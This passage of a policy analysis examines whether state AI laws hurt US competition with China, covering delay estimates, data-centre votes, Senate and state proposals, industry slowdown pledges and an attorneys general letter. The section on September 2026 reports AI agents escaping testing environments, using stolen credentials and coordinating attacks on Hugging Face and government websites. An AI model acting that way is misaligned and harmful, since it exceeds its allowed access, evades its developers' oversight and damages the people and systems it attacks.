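Selective enforcement also creates problems for Chinese companies. A developer that does not know when officials will turn strict faces the same uncertainty that American companies complain about, with less chance of winning in court. A central government can also push many companies into the same mistake. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's may have helped Huawei in the long run, but it left developers with weaker chips when they already had too few.

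The comparison therefore supports the claim that China can lift such burdens quickly if it decides they are hurting its developers, but not the broader claim that Chinese firms are free of them.

### How long a delay would have to be

Nobody has measured how much state laws delay American models, but we can calculate how large the delay would have to be. The calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that American developers release a leading model every six months, that state laws delay each one by the same amount, and that Chinese developers keep to their own schedule.

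How much paperwork slows a developer depends on whether the delays accumulate. If engineers can start the next model while lawyers finish the paperwork for the last one, every release is late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to wait until the last model is released, the delays add up, and after two years the developer is four delays behind.

| American lead at the start | Delay that would close it if delays do not add up | Delay per model that would close it in two years if they do |
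|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | about 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 6 months | about 6 weeks |
| 9 months | 9 months | about 10 weeks |

The first two rows cover the range that DeepSeek's researchers gave in October, and the last uses their estimate of the gap without distillation.

Rinehart's figure for the federal reporting proposal was 333 hours of work per company each year. If four people shared that work and did none of it until a model was ready, it would take them about two weeks a year, or one week per model at two models a year. Over four models, the delays would total four weeks, which is nearly a third of a three-month lead or about a sixth of a six-month one. If industry groups were right that the official estimate was far too low, and the work took three times as long, the delays would total about twelve weeks, almost the whole three-month lead.

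The speed version of the argument has some basis, because a short delay to every model could matter if the lead is only three months and the delays add up. But this assumes that a developer worth billions of dollars would leave a routine report until the last minute, assign four people to it, and stop all other work while they write it. A sensible company would assign more staff and write most of the report during testing, which would bring the delay close to zero.

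If Chinese developers depend on distillation, part of each American delay passes on to them. If half of it did, every delay in the table would have to be twice as long to have the same effect. A supporter of the China-competition argument could reply that AI now helps to build its successors, so a week lost today matters more than a week lost later. This is a serious point, but a delay to the public release does not stop a company's own researchers from using the model in the meantime, and SB 53 does not require them to wait for permission.

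A delay of several months is more plausible if officials have to approve each model, as Baidu's experience shows. The risk of such a delay would be a good argument against a state or federal licensing law.

### Local limits on data centres

Local decisions about land and electricity could affect American capacity more directly than state AI laws do. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction, according to Political Wire. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

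Colossus 2 has about fourteen times as much computing power as Horinger, so a town that blocked a project the size of Colossus 2 would keep more capacity from American developers than Huawei has at any known site in China. Building somewhere else also takes time. At Horinger, where the authorities demolished villages to make room, the first AI building began operating 20 months after the land was cleared. An American company that loses a site after months of planning could easily be delayed longer than it would be by writing a safety report for California.

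The votes may matter less than this suggests. A company that cannot build in one county can try the next, while a law about chatbots applies wherever the company has customers. Most proposed data centres are much smaller than Colossus 2, and many serve ordinary websites and business software as well as AI. The 41 measures covered a tiny part of the country, but they would become a national problem if they spread to the limited number of places with enough spare power, or if companies stopped proposing sites because they expected to lose. It is too soon to know whether either will happen.

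Residents also have a better claim to decide on local data centers than a state has to decide on a frontier model. They live with the noise and may pay more for electricity, while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. People who cite competition with China are asking residents to accept these burdens for the sake of the whole country. Such requests are common, but they usually come with compensation.

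In his December 2025 order, Trump exempted most state rules on data centres from the bill he asked for, though competing with China would seem to call for a hard line against them. An order of July 2025 had sped up federal permits for data centres and offered federal land, but left local zoning alone. The White House's March 2026 recommendations also kept the states' zoning powers. The exemption may have been politically necessary, since opposition to data centres is strong in Republican areas too.

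A county would still have been free to vote down a data centre if Congress had passed either of the two House proposals before November.

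## The dispute of September 2026 and the elections after it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reported that an unknown attacker was breaking into its systems. Within a week OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted dangerously.

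These incidents changed how people used the China argument. Until then, they had mostly cited the race with China to oppose state laws, but in September many cited it to oppose slowing down, because the heads of several leading AI companies had just proposed a slowdown. The White House's standing threat to sue states over their AI laws came from the December 2025 order, and the Justice Department was already backing xAI against Minnesota.

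### California's new laws

Gavin Newsom signed 35 bills on AI, children's online safety and data centres in September, a total summed from the figures in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The first two, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

Those two laws mainly concern the people who check AI systems, but they could affect developers in every state. Illinois and both House bills call for audits of frontier models. If companies prefer evaluators with a Californian certificate, California will influence audits far beyond its borders, which is the "Sacramento effect" that R Street warned about. If Congress created a federal licence for auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposed, an auditor might need approval from both California and the federal government.

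Most of the other new laws affect companies that use AI or offer it to children. SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside audits of child safety. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September, stops employers from leaving decisions about discipline and firing to AI alone. Seven laws regulate data centres' energy and water use. Newsom vetoed several bills that unions had backed, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI.

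Of the month's laws, SB 1119 would affect a 20-person startup with a companion chatbot most, because of the cost of the audits. The laws are good evidence that big states keep adding rules, but weaker evidence that those rules hurt the US in its competition with China, because none of the laws Lau and colleagues describe requires a frontier developer to delay a model. The data centre laws seem most likely to affect American capacity.

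### A Senate draft with a power to block models

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she described a dispute over how far the bill should go, though she still thought the bill was the most likely route to action that year.

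John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the main terms, which came from Senate aides and others involved in the talks:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", so they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
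- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the risk that someone uses a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

A duty of care would go further than the state laws it replaced. SB 53 holds a developer to its own safety plan, but under a duty of care, officials or judges could decide that the plan was inadequate. Senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

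At his May 2025 hearing, Cruz invited witnesses to condemn "prior approval". Sixteen months later, he was negotiating a bill that would let officials stop a release. That power differs somewhat from prior approval, because a company would not have to wait for permission each time and could go ahead unless officials stepped in.

That difference might disappear in the argument over testing. Klobuchar wanted to make developers work with government experts to test their models, and Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. Requiring a model to pass those tests before release would be close to requiring prior approval. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified control of the tests as the main fight and noted that the senators had published no text.

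The draft fits the coherence version of the China-competition argument, because federal laboratories have expertise in nuclear and biological weapons that no state agency has, and a federal official could stop a dangerous model everywhere at once. It is a poor fit for the speed version, since a disputed release could easily be held up in federal court for longer than SB 53's paperwork would take. It would also not help small firms. The preemption clause, as the aides described it, would probably override the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk, but startups would still have to follow every state rule on chatbots and hiring.

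Congress had little time in any case, with the House due to sit for one week before the elections on 3 November and the Senate for three. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and said only that he might hold one in September. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

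### Amodei's call to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on the industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He said this had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that progress could outpace developers' ability to control the resulting systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he saw as a warning. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

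Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators, who would have the same sort of access to a company as its employees and could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising that compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei did not want to halt training altogether, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

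Altman agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar promises.

Others doubted Amodei's motives. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but co-chaired a White House advisory council, said the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the opposite side, because he did not want the industry to regulate itself. He added that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a good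 reason for somebody other than the companies to set the pace.

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. About a week after his essay, four customers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown.

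Only Congress can exempt companies from federal competition law. States have their own competition laws, so Congress might have to preempt those too before companies could safely agree on a common pace of development. In that case, preemption would help American developers slow down, which is the opposite of the reason Trump gave for it.

### Who cited China, and why

Trump rejected the proposal the next day. When reporters in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that the government could add "guardrails" but didn't name any. On 14 September, in a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a conference, he called the warnings "a hoax".

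In a social media post on 19 September, Trump said he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a new official to oversee AI. He blamed Democrats for the growing worry about AI and data centres, and promised that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry. The administration had hindered the industry in June, when it barred Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because of cybersecurity fears.

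In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) supported Trump with the fullest published case against a slowdown. The table shows how he and others argued from the rivalry with China that month.

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted | Version of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | The United States leads and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins" | No slowdown | Speed |
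| Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker | Losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat" | Some safety measures that would not cost the country its lead | Speed |
| Leavy | China already leads in open-weight models | No slowdown, and freedom to release open-weight models | Speed, and the spread of American technology |
| Amodei | Coordination could slow progress without giving up "the United States' lead in AI" | Common standards at home, then talks with authoritarian governments | Coherence |
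| Jacob Coxon | Without cooperation, "we risk running the same race with China" | Both countries slowing down together | None; he wanted to end the race |

None of these remarks was about state law. In the statements that Rozen quoted, the senators who were drafting a preemption clause, Cruz, Klobuchar and Cantwell, talked about biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and testing, and did not cite China.

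Competition with China is cited both against slowing AI development and against state AI laws, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. Someone can agree with everything Trump said in Ireland and still accept SB 53, because a law that requires a safety plan does not require a slowdown. Someone could also support Amodei's slowdown but think that fifty sets of state rules are a poor way to achieve it.

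### Whether slowing down helps China

The companies' pledges pose a problem for the claim that whatever slows American developers helps China, because a company that slows itself down would then help China as much as a state that slows it down. Sacks had attacked state AI laws in December 2025, yet he now said he supported worried developers' decision to be responsible and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He could answer that a company knows better than a state legislature when a delay is worthwhile. That may be right, but it is an argument about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on competition with China.

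The burden of state law also looks small next to the pledges. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability, which is longer than the entire American lead of about three to eight months. Nobody has shown that a state law delayed a frontier model at all.

For the same reason, the fear of a one-sided slowdown deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose American developers have a six-month lead, then work at two-thirds of their usual pace for a year while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Americans would make eight months' progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead would shrink to two months. After another six months at those speeds, the lead would be gone.

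The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which distillation makes doubtful. If China's progress fell by half as much as America's, China would make ten months' worth of progress in the year, and the lead would shrink to four months instead of two. Amodei's claim that pacing need not sacrifice the lead therefore depends on China slowing down as well, or on something else holding it back.

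In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed federal legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. So he accepts the first step of the China-competition argument, that the US lead matters, but still wants the government to limit developers' speed. He relies on chip controls to make that safe.

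Coxon was more optimistic. He hoped that Chinese researchers would see the same dangers and thought it "should be easy" to cooperate on slowing down. Verifying an agreement may be harder than reaching one. Satellite photographs gave Epoch AI only a rough estimate of the computing capacity at Horinger, and they cannot show which model the chips there are training. The United States and China took a first step in September, when Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which helps each side learn about accidents but does not slow AI development.

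Leavy's objection is partly about influence. He argues that one way to win is to make the open-weight model everyone else builds on, and that China is already doing this. Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, had three billion downloads in six months. If American rules required owners to be able to withdraw a model that goes wrong, nobody could release an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. This is a good point about rule design, and it would apply to state law as much as federal law. But downloads measure how widely people use a model, and China leads in downloads while trailing in ability.

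An agreement with China is a federal task. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported that House Democrats were circulating a letter by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona that urged Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. Ten days after that report, many of the states' lawyers asked for much the same thing.

### The attorneys general's letter

A group of 26 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, released a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 24 September. *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (ABC News, 2026) counted 23 states but named 24, probably because it mentioned New York separately. The District of Columbia and American Samoa bring the total to 26, which matches the number in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

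The attorneys general wrote that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", although they were already using state laws against AI companies. In the summary by the Illinois Attorney General's Office, they asked Congress for:

- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, with experts in charge;
- a uniform response to AI incidents, led by the government, with public findings;
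- experienced leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- a ban on preempting state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

So the signers accepted central oversight but rejected a federal ceiling on state AI laws. A supporter of the coherence version of the argument could have written most of their list. They wanted Washington to oversee testing, investigate accidents and deal with foreign governments, and they warned that AI could soon threaten national security. William Tong of Connecticut asked for "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

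They cited China too, but to show that the danger was shared. According to their letter, at least one Chinese laboratory had reported an incident similar to OpenAI's.

Their position is consistent on testing, because a company can give its model to federal experts and also publish a safety plan for California. A uniform response to incidents is harder to combine with state rules, since a developer might have to answer to federal investigators and several states at once during an emergency. New York's option of deferring to a federal reporting rule partly solves this problem.

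The pace of AI development is the hardest case for the attorneys general. If the United States and China agreed to limit it, a federal floor would still let any state set a tighter limit. California is home to most of the leading American developers, so it could slow them down more than the agreement required, and China would have no reason to match it. A federal ceiling on that one subject would prevent states from doing this, and Congress could add it without overriding state laws on chatbots, hiring or disclosure. The attorneys general's blanket ban on preemption would rule out such a ceiling.

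Their letter, which asked for federal AI laws, had fewer signatures and drew fewer Republicans than an earlier one on the narrower question of whether Congress should block state AI laws. In November 2025, attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia had urged Congress not to do so, Carrier Management (2025) reported. James led that effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. The attorneys general of Utah and New Hampshire did not sign the September 2026 letter, and Connecticut Daily Intel identified only one Republican who did, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma.

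But in early August, 15 Republican attorneys general responded to the incidents with a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. They cited an interim Hugging Face report of more than 17,000 hostile actions by the agent. Drummond's was the only state office to sign both letters, so the two sets of signatories may have represented as many as 38 states.

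In their September letter, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had first described a few agents pursuing a narrow goal, but that outside researchers later found more than 1,200 had been working together as early as May. The attorneys general thought companies might be able to prevent such harm on their own, but that "their incentives make it unlikely".

### OpenAI's pause and the company accord

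On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, in the same week as reports that its agents had got into American and Australian government websites. Three days later the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model and a leading American one, because of safety concerns.

Florida was trying to do something similar. It sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If it succeeds, supporters of preemption will have a clear example of a state holding up a frontier developer, which they have lacked since 2025. Because Republicans control Florida, the example would be harder to blame on California.

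Johnson had called for "one big meeting" with industry leaders, and Trump held one at the White House on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed an accord with him on frontier model safety. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

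The accord gives the leading developers something like a national standard, and its terms as written resemble the safety plans and audits in the FRONTIER Act. It came about much faster than any bill. But it is voluntary, so it cannot displace a state law or bind a developer that didn't sign. A company that did sign still has to comply with SB 53 in full. Amodei thought the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

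The accord also weakens one argument for preemption. Trump had promised ten days earlier not to hinder the industry in any way, and he evidently did not think that outside auditors would cause the US to lose the AI race to China. He could reply that companies can drop a voluntary promise if it slows them down but must obey a law. That is true, but it is also the main objection to relying on the accord. If the companies keep their promises, most of the audit work will take them the same time under the accord as under Illinois law.

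### Congress after the elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections on 3 November and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The change makes a broad ceiling on state laws less likely. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Cantwell, led the fight against the 2025 moratorium. She has produced her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that Congress should act to slow the pace of development. But Democrats cannot pass a national standard alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Any federal law will therefore need support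 from both people who want a ceiling and people who want a floor.

Lori Trahan's November 2026 outline shows where House Democrats may start. It would turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state rules into a floor, so states could keep or pass stronger ones. Ted Lieu's Democratic framework was also due by the end of the year.

A floor would initially place only a modest burden on a frontier developer, because the California and New York laws overlap so heavily. But the developer would lose protection from whatever a state adds next. Obernolte would lose more, because a floor would give Democrats the federal duties without the preemption he wanted in exchange. He might still value a single federal office with enough experts to test frontier models, which is the part of the coherence version that does not require a ceiling.

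*Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported on 6 November that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The group would also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is probably the "AI Force" from Trump's post under a new name. It has a different job from the AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws. The new group can enforce existing federal laws, but it cannot create the national standard that Trump asked Congress for.

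By early December Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. It was considering tighter controls on AI chips in the annual defence bill. Republican leaders had tried to attach preemption to the previous year's defence bill. New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new members of Congress begin their terms.
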